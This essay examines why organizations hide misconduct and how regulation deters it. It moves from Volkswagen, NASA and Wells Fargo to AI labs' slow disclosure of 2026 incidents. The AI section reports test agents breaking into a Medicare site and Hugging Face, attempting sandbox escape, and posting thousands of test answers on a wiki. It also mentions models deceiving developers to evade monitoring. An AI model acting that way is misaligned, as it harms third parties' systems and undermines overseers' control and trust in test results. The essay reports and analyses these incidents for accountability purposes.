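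Boards can also be slow to recover pay from executives. The American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees, most of them junior, for opening accounts that customers had not asked for, before its board took back pay from the chief executive and the head of retail banking. The two lost more than $100 million between them, which was a serious penalty, but it came after years of dismissals among junior staff.

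### Rewarding a company for looking

Arlen and Kraakman propose reducing penalties for companies that police themselves. This aims to change the company's calculations, but it also exposes managers who conceal for their own reasons.

Since 1995 the EPA has waived much of the penalty for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their compliance. These facilities may have been more conscientious to begin with, although Toffel and Short tried to account for this.

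A common failure is paper compliance, in which a company adopts a programme to satisfy the authorities and carries on as before. GE, for example, had a written ban on collusion while its managers were fixing prices. Short and Toffel (2010) found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had poor records. A lenient policy is therefore risky with the companies that most need to change, and it cannot replace inspection.

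Leniency for companies that confess has probably worked best against price-fixing. In 1993 American prosecutors began to guarantee immunity to the first company in a cartel to confess before an investigation started. Nathan Miller (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose at first and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if the policy exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The policy works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A company that hides a fault by itself faces that risk only from its own employees.

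### Protecting employees who report

Employees often discover misconduct that regulators miss. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the securities regulator 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

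Paying informants seems to help expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where American law often gives informants a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but employees who risk their careers have good reason to want more than a promise that the company will not retaliate.

Protected reporting raises the chance of detection, so it should help against both kinds of calculation. It can also reduce structural secrecy by letting engineers bypass the people who summarize their work. Its best-known failure is retaliation, which can come from senior executives. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter, but he kept his job.

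Reporting is much less effective against normalized deviance, because people do not report what they consider normal. Since 1976, American aviation has partly addressed this problem by letting pilots report mistakes and near misses to NASA in confidence. The FAA generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. The pilot does not have to accuse anyone or decide how serious the event was. A manufacturer could collect reports of small departures from procedure in the same way, provided someone outside the work group read them.

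### Monitors and inspectors

An outside monitor could help under all three accounts. He may find what leaders or managers are hiding, or question a practice that everyone inside takes for granted. Volkswagen's plea agreement required the company to accept and fund a monitor for three years. The monitor, former US deputy attorney general Larry Thompson, certified in 2020 that Volkswagen's compliance programme was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect fraud and environmental violations.

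That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a company can have a well-designed programme that its engineers ignore. Outsiders can rarely check a monitor's work, since most monitoring reports stay confidential. In 2017 an American appeals court refused to release a monitor's report on the bank HSBC.

How a company's outside auditors are chosen and paid also affects its conduct. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in which they assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.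 Boeing's authorized representatives work under conditions closer to the old arrangement.

Frequent inspection is central to Vaughan's recommendations, under which regulators also negotiate improvements and keep penalties in reserve. An inspector who does not share the work group's habits may notice what its members have stopped seeing. Vaughan concedes that some employees may respond by hiding their deviance more carefully.

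The best evidence that inspection works comes from workplace safety. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared California workplaces that the state randomly chose to inspect with similar workplaces it did not choose. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Random selection makes it unlikely that the two groups differed in other ways. The injury data came from insurance claims, so employers could not have produced the improvement simply by tidying up for the inspector.

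More inspections do not always help. In a later experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2018) roughly doubled inspections at some factories, but pollution hardly fell. Regulators already knew the worst offenders, and the extra visits, assigned at random, mostly found violations too small for them to punish. The paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied already had about one inspection a year, which may explain why one more made little difference.

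Regulators may do better to concentrate on companies with bad records. In *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, some often and others not at all. Kluin and colleagues also warn that managers who think regulation is excessive or unfair may break rules out of defiance. A regulator can reduce that risk by visiting companies with good records less often, although a company that conceals its offences well will also have a good record.

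### Changing what people know and what they have to achieve

Vaughan's other proposals address the conditions that produce normalized deviance. For structural secrecy, she draws on the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who argued in *Where the Law Ends* (1975) that the law should focus on how companies make decisions more than on the decisions themselves. Stone wanted some directors to represent the public. He also wanted courts to use settlements to "mend the information net" by specifying what a company must record and who must receive it.

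In a settlement with the boiler maker, for example, a court could require engineers to send a named director every leak reading above 5 millilitres, unsummarized and alongside the original limit. The engineers could still argue that 7 was safe, but they could no longer start treating 7 as the limit without anyone outside the group noticing. The director would also find it hard to claim later that he hadn't been told.

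NASA's experience shows how such reforms can fail. Its reviewers already received more information than they could read, so a new duty to report may only add to what goes unread. The agency also set up a new safety office after Challenger, but when Columbia was lost 17 years later, investigators found that safety staff still depended on funding from the programme they were supposed to check.

Production pressure needs a different remedy, and Vaughan suggests that regulators require top managers to bring their goals into line with the resources available. A company that dismisses a fifth of its staff and keeps the same output target, for example, is asking each remaining employee to do 25% more. Under her proposal, regulators could hold top managers accountable for what their subordinates did, even without a "smoking gun" showing that they had ordered it. A leader who set an impossible deadline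 would no longer be protected by not asking how his staff met it.

Vaughan offers no evidence that this would work, and regulators would find it hard to apply because they would have to judge whether a schedule was realistic, usually while knowing less about the product than the company does. Ambitious targets also produce improvements, and a regulator who vetoed them could make products more expensive without making them safer.

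Regulators could start by comparing companies. The Pinto's unusually short development time would have justified asking Ford which tests it had completed before it began tooling the factory and what the results were, even though it did not prove that Ford had cut corners.

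## How has disclosure failed at AI labs, and who decided?

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models before release, so a lab may be the only one that knows when a test goes wrong. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic both had to decide when to tell outsiders that models under test had broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI's decision about when to notify the Australian government is the best documented, because an OpenAI executive testified about it and the government released its own messages.

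### A question about skin medicines

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The model was an *agent* that carried out tasks on the internet by itself. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). On 18 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got past the site's public pages and retrieved non-public files and statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

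OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI then began searching its records for similar cases. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament in November, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws.

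OpenAI had therefore been unaware of the breach for up to eight weeks, and then kept it from Australia for at least four. The government added to the delay. Staff at Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They then had to confirm that the flaw was real, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

### Why OpenAI waited

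Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said people at the company had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He defended neither reason and said OpenAI would now notify people even when it had only partial information.

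Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but after four weeks of it OpenAI still sent an inaccurate notice. In the email, OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. On 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have discovered this only after sending the email, and the credentials may have been unimportant. Either way, a brief warning in August would have let the agency start examining its own server a month earlier.

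The second reason fits the wording of the email, which said that a model had "identified" a "security vulnerability". Security researchers often use inboxes like this one to report flaws in other people's systems. OpenAI's staff seem to have followed the same routine, even though their own model had exploited the flaw. Ford's recall coordinator made a comparable mistake by sorting burned-out Pintos into familiar categories.

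However, OpenAI's legal and security teams produced the email, using AI for parts of the text, and people reviewed and sent it, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed in HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*. The lawyers' involvement makes it less likely that everyone saw the matter as purely technical, but it does not prove that anyone was calculating OpenAI's liability, since lawyers check plenty of routine notices. Kwon had told the committee that he did not think staff had used AI to write the email, but that he would check. He evidently had not handled it himself, so his account of what people were thinking may be second-hand.

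OpenAI's wording also varied. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites in ways they "were not authorised to". Eight days later, Kwon's prepared statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), used "not directed to" instead. The later wording is a weaker admission to a government that was considering whether OpenAI had broken the law, though the change may mean nothing.

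### Had anyone told the chief executive?

On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person but did not mention the breach. OpenAI's security team had known about it for at least 20 days, and the email came nine days after the meeting.

If he knew, he withheld news of a breach of a government system from one of that government's most senior ministers. If he did not, either his staff had not passed it up to him or nobody preparing him for the meeting made the connection, which would be a fairly ordinary case of structural secrecy. Neither Kwon's explanation nor the Australian messages show which is true. The messages come from the government's files, so they include what OpenAI told Australia but not what OpenAI's employees told each other.

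Altman declined to appear at the inquiry (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon is senior enough to speak for the company, but only Altman could have testified to what he knew on 1 September.

### Late discovery and late disclosure

News reports often give only the total time between a breach and its disclosure, which doesn't show whether the company was slow to discover the breach or slow to report it. Slow discovery is a monitoring problem, whereas slow reporting after a prompt discovery means somebody decided to wait or failed to decide.

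| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI disclosed it | Who already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | The next day | Hugging Face, which had announced it |
| Breach of the Medicare site | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, by email | Apparently nobody outside OpenAI |
| Posts on a German wiki | From 24 May | Weeks before disclosure, perhaps by 21 June | 5 September | Outside researchers, who had published a report |

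In the third case, OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant German software wiki with about 17,000 posts, mostly to share answers to timed test questions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that someone using OpenAI's network browsed the wiki on 21 June and that the posts stopped the next day. That suggests an employee knew by then, but it does not show how far up the company anyone knew.

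OpenAI disclosed fastest when the victim had already gone public, but took four weeks when the victim didn't know what had happened. It discussed the wiki only after outsiders had exposed it. We would expect this from a company that discloses when it can no longer keep a secret. However, three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Hugging Face attack was also the most serious, which would have been a reason to hurry.

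The delay before disclosure has since shortened. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that it had notified New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. By then the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had publicly complained about the delay, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports, so OpenAI was under close scrutiny when it improved.

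Anthropic's record is harder to divide in this way. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. More than three months may have passed between a breach and its disclosure. But Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. If that review uncovered the three breaches, Anthropic disclosed them within about two weeks of finding them, and nearly all of the delay came before it found them.

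Orr also said that Anthropic would have told Australia about a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". That was easy for a competitor to say, since Anthropic had found no breach of an Australian government system.

If Google, Meta or any other lab has reported no such incident, it may have contained its models better or searched less. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through what it describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. A lab that never searches looks better than one that searches thoroughly and reports a month late, because it has no known incident to disclose.

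### Did OpenAI calculate?

Some evidence suggests that the company calculated when to disclose. OpenAI had a motive to wait, because on 7 August it had announced a delay to a new model, Astra, while it strengthened its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). News five days later that another model had entered a government system would have been unwelcome. The wiki case is stronger evidence of a choice. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, according to Reuters reporting cited in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer, Fortune (2026) reports.

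But OpenAI did tell Australia in the end, and Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. The simplest amoral calculator would have said nothing, but a more careful one might still have confessed, because exposure usually does more damage than confession. If it does three times as much, silence is the better choice only while the chance of exposure is below one in three. By September many people at OpenAI were reviewing old incidents, and the wiki story had just come out. OpenAI emailed Services Australia five days after it admitted the wiki incident. The timing is consistent with OpenAI having come to think exposure more likely, but also with it working through a list of notifications, since it had said on 5 September that it was still notifying others its models had affected.

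Manager-level calculation would mean that someone delayed disclosure to protect themselves, perhaps a manager responsible for the test or for the monitoring that missed the breach. That person would have had reason to keep the news from Altman. There is no evidence of this, and outsiders would find it hard to detect because OpenAI has not said who decided to wait.

Normalized deviance fits the wiki case better than the Medicare case. OpenAI explained that it had historically treated *misalignment*, in which a model does things its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question" to write up in technical publications. It saw the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already documented. NASA's engineers had treated damaged O-rings in much the same way. In August, however, OpenAI's staff had just treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and announced it within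 a day. A model breaking into a Medicare server resembled that attack much more than it resembled odd posts on a wiki.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already applied Vaughan's term to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies come to trust unreliable AI systems because nothing has gone badly wrong so far, and then remove the checks on them. This could help explain why a lab would let an agent act on the internet with few safeguards, but it is not evidence about why a lab would keep quiet afterwards.

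It is unclear whether the four-week delay broke a rule, so asking whether people knew they were breaking one does not help much here. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its own voluntary notices. The delay looks most like a choice about timing by people who had no deadline, intended to tell Australia eventually and saw no urgency. That reading relies heavily on OpenAI's own explanation. The company's internal messages between 12 August and 10 September could confirm or refute it, particularly any that mention Altman's meeting with Marles or the likely press coverage.

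### What OpenAI volunteered

OpenAI disclosed much that it could have kept private. By October it had notified more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. It also said it was spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing old records, which a company practising wilful blindness would not do. On 5 August it had published an account of mishaps in tests run by outside evaluators. In one, as Willison (2026) noted, a model attacked a real website because its address happened to match a fictional target's.

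After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how its agents had behaved. The groups published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited them to the events of 7–13 July. A later Fortune article (2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the internal model that was largely responsible for starting the attack. They could not examine the agents' earlier attempts to break out of the test environment, or what OpenAI did after discovering the attack. OpenAI had also failed to preserve about 10% of the logs.

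Few companies in the earlier cases let outsiders investigate so soon. Volkswagen's employees deleted thousands of documents in the weeks before the fraud became public, whereas there is no sign that OpenAI lost its logs on purpose. But METR and Redwood studied what the agents did, and the restrictions largely kept them from studying what managers knew and when, so their investigation could not have uncovered a decision to conceal.

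### Less time to test

Reports of production pressure at AI labs mostly concern testing before release. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams.

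In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true of tests that repeat known questions, but it is less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of yet, which testers find by trying things out over weeks.

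Shorter testing, like a decision not to look for problems, leaves a lab knowing less about its model, but it is not concealment in itself. A manager who cuts testing from months to days may not intend that effect and may simply want to launch before a competitor does.

Competition has also affected what labs promise. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The policy is public, but it lets OpenAI loosen its own limits because of a competitor's conduct, much as Ford's recall department excused the Pinto by comparing it with other small cars.

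Pressure may have delayed disclosure at Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. By calling the early version experimental, Google let people use the model before they could read how it had been tested. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking a transparency commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before.

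Most of this evidence comes from anonymous employees, who may be the most dissatisfied ones, and none of it connects a release schedule to the Medicare delay. OpenAI also held back Astra in August 2026, which shows that safety sometimes takes priority over a release, although it did so only after its agents had attacked another firm.

### What happens to people who object

OpenAI's leaders had faced a disclosure decision once before, and their reasons in that case are known. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details about its technology. Executives told employees and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Normalized deviance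 cannot explain this decision, because senior people knew the facts and chose not to disclose them outside the company. They may have honestly believed that outsiders did not need to know, but disclosure would also have embarrassed them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. The company said he had leaked information and that it had not fired him over his security concerns. He said the alleged leak was a pretext.

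Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so his signature does not prove he knew about the provision, but it shows he could have known. OpenAI dropped the provision and released former employees from the agreements.

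In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and it denies their account of the reason. Outsiders can rarely settle such a dispute, because the employer holds the personnel records and has legal reasons not to publish them, and dismissed employees have an interest in saying they lost their jobs over their principles. Aschenbrenner's case remains unresolved for the same reasons.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from pressing for disclosure, even if OpenAI is right about them. An engineer who finds an unreported breach in old records has to guess how the company will treat him if he insists on telling the victim. He hasn't seen the personnel files and knows only that three people who worked on safety are gone.

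## What would deter concealment at an AI lab?

Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws that require AI labs to disclose risks and incidents. These laws would be of limited help to an engineer who finds an unreported breach in old records, because most of the incidents they cover are far worse than a breached website and none of the four imposes fines on a manager who keeps quiet.

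### What the four laws punish

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a *framework*, which is their own set of rules for measuring and limiting catastrophic risk. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller developers have some of the same duties, but only the large ones can be fined.

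New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version leaves out the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Illinois's SB 315 includes both, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits.

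The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules. The grounds include giving the Commission misleading information. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

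| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under an optional code |
| Protection for employees who report | Safety staff | None in this law | Safety staff | Under a general EU directive |
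| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the optional code |

All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the first version of New York's act set fines of $10 million and $30 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) described the remaining stakes as "modest". A lab could be fined for each of several violations, but it would take 2,800 fines of $1 million to match Volkswagen's criminal fine alone.

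Labs can show that they comply with the EU's rules by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. A lab that signs up has to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks the most serious risks, and give those people enough resources. It also promises a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and their incentives do not encourage excessive risk-taking. One suggested sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Boeing's surveys show that such answers can be informative, but also that a company can receive bad ones and carry on as before.

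### The incidents that a lab can keep to itself

The three state laws define a *critical safety incident* in almost the same words. The first kind is death or injury after a lab loses control of a model, or after someone gains unauthorized access to the numbers that determine how it behaves. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

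OpenAI's breach of the Medicare site did none of this, as far as anyone knows, so even a 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied. The laws also have labs report to the state, and do not require a lab to tell the organization whose computers its model entered.

California narrowed the definition of a reportable incident while the bill was in the legislature, limiting some categories to incidents that had done actual harm. This spares officials many trivial reports but leaves out most near misses. Under a similar rule, NASA would not have had to report an O-ring that came back scorched but had held.

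Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which would fit the Medicare case better. Information Age reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry they would welcome it. Their support commits them to little until the government decides which incidents companies must report.

The laws also differ on when the deadline starts. California's 15 days start on the day the developer discovers the incident, so a lab can argue that it is still establishing what happened. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI's explanation that it wanted more facts before contacting Australia would be a poor defence under that rule, particularly since a lab can amend its report later.

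A California law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law, but only if their job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to his dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. This would help employees in disputes like the recent ones at OpenAI, where the employer holds most of the evidence. The law would not necessarily protect an engineer who reported a Medicare-style breach, because the breach did not threaten a catastrophe and the law did not require disclosure. He might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

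Large developers in California must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share their reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This bypasses the managers who summarize reports for the board, but quarterly sharing can be too slow. A concern that an engineer raised in mid-August could reach the directors after OpenAI had already emailed Services Australia.

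### What a fine costs an employee with shares

AI labs pay many of their staff partly in shares, but a fine on the company can still cost a manager very little. Suppose an OpenAI manager holds $5 million of shares. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, so if a $1 million fine lowers its value by $1 million, the manager loses about $6.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would reduce the loss to $4. The maximum European fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year. Sherwood News put OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, and an Axios report of September 2026, based on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Annualized figures project recent revenue over a full year, so for a company growing this fast they exceed what it has taken in. The table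 probably overstates the European fines as a result.

| Fine | Employee's loss at $852 billion | Employee's loss at $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (state maximum for a first violation) | $6 | $4 |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | $18 | $11 |
| $600 million (3% of $20 billion) | $3,500 | $2,100 |
| $2.1 billion (3% of $70 billion) | $12,300 | $7,500 |

The boiler maker's head of quality stood to gain $150,000. For a fine to cost this employee the same amount, it would have to take 3% of OpenAI's value, which is almost $26 billion at the lower valuation.

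Lost reputation or a halted release could cost far more. If customers' distrust took 10% off the company's value, the employee would lose $500,000. With revenue of $70 billion a year, OpenAI would lose about $580 million if that revenue fell by a tenth for one month. The Commission can also recall models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

It is less clear that such losses are likely. OpenAI was seeking the $1.4 trillion valuation about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The valuation might have been higher without the attack, and investors may be harder on a lab caught hiding an incident than on one that discloses it. But an employee who watched this happen could reasonably doubt that bad news would cost him much.

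Shares can also give him a reason to keep quiet. Labs have sometimes let staff sell shares to outside investors while the company was still private. If disclosing an incident just before such a sale would lower the valuation by 2%, this employee would avoid a $100,000 loss by delaying the news until he had sold, and the buyers would bear that loss instead.

### Larger fines for labs that calculate

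If a lab's leaders weigh the gain from hiding something against the penalty, the state fines alone are too small to influence them. With a 20% chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters only concealment worth less than $200,000. If hiding a bad test result is worth $100 million because the lab can release its model on time, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million. The European maximum would be enough for a lab with $20 billion in turnover only if the Commission imposed nearly all of it, and the Commission has not had its powers long enough to show how it will use them.

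In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. No lab could pay for a true catastrophe, so the threat of liability adds little once the damage exceeds what the lab is worth. Punitive damages for a smaller accident would make the lab pay for the risk it took while it still has money. Courts would have to estimate the probability of the worse outcome, usually with less information than the lab. The proposal is aimed at recklessness rather than concealment, and a lab that could owe billions for a small accident would have more reason to hide it.

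Any larger fine would therefore need a steep discount for labs that report promptly. Otherwise, a lab that has already had an incident would be in Volkswagen's position in 2014, when a higher penalty made lying more attractive.

### Putting a manager's own shares at risk

A manager who conceals to protect himself is deterred less by the size of the company's fine than by the chance that someone will trace the decision to him. The laws do little to increase that chance. California requires each framework to describe how the lab governs itself internally, and the European code asks labs to allocate responsibility. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes a little further by requiring the auditor to assess whether the lab has designated senior people to carry out its controls and given them real power. That would help to expose a safety chief who cannot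 delay a launch. But none of these laws lets anyone penalize the named manager at a lab, as British regulators can at a bank.

Pay recovery could be much stronger at a lab than at a carmaker because so much of the pay is in shares. Suppose $2 million of the employee's $5 million is in unvested shares, which the lab can cancel if he hides an incident. With a 20% chance of detection and a 90% chance that the lab correctly blames him, his expected loss is $360,000. The holding that passed on only $6 of a fine would then be a serious deterrent, provided that he can't sell the shares or leave with them first.

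The lab could use this power against the wrong people. OpenAI used the threat of lost shares in its old exit agreements to discourage criticism. A lab could also accuse a subordinate of concealment to protect his superiors. A recovery scheme would be safer if someone outside management had to determine that concealment had taken place, and if the lab could not cancel an employee's shares for reporting to a regulator. But the outsider would have to rely largely on the lab's records.

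### Limits that people cannot quietly move

Employees who think an incident is unimportant won't worry about fines or their shares, but they may still comply with a rule that requires no judgment from them. For example, a lab could decide in advance that whenever a model enters a system without permission, the lab will notify the system's owner within 72 hours, whatever its staff think of the incident. Somebody would still have to recognize that the model lacked permission. But such a rule would have given OpenAI's staff less room to treat the Medicare breach as a technical matter.

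Such a rule would also produce many trivial reports, and a deadline is of little use if nobody reads them. Services Australia was slow to notice even a single email about a real breach.

Labs have set similar limits for their models, promising to stop or add safeguards if a test shows a dangerous capability. These limits have been easy to change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside experts, in a review for the Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its strong views on AI. A lab may also have changed a threshold because it learned that the early one measured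 the wrong thing, though NASA's engineers had technical reasons for each of their changes too.

California's law makes such changes visible by requiring a large developer that materially alters its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under a similar rule, the boiler maker would have to announce that it had raised its limit from 5 millilitres to 7 and explain why. The law would not catch a lab that kept its threshold but gradually changed how it ran the test.

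Fining a lab for breaking its own framework also gives its lawyers a reason to make the framework vague, because a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a precise test score. New York requires a description "in detail", which may help if the state's new office rejects vague frameworks.

### Who lets the evaluators in?

An outsider who works inside a lab may notice what its staff no longer notice. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in its work, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The commitments are voluntary, so their value depends on what the labs let the evaluators see and publish, and on whether a lab can dismiss them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited investigators in but withheld the most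 important model from them.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators who can only ask a model questions will miss faults. They want auditors to have access to the model's internal workings and to documents about how the developer built and tested it. The documents matter most for exposing concealment, since auditors cannot learn from a model's answers what its developers knew or when they knew it.

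From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and payment must not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

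But the lab still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. A state could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, though it might struggle to find enough auditors who understood the models and had not recently worked for one of the labs. Illinois also allows labs to make auditors read material on the premises and to restrict note-taking. Labs need to guard against theft, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare this year's account with last year's.

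The audit covers only the part of the law on frameworks, public reports and false statements. The duty to report incidents is in a separate part, so an auditor might check that a lab has a procedure for identifying incidents without checking whether it reported them all.

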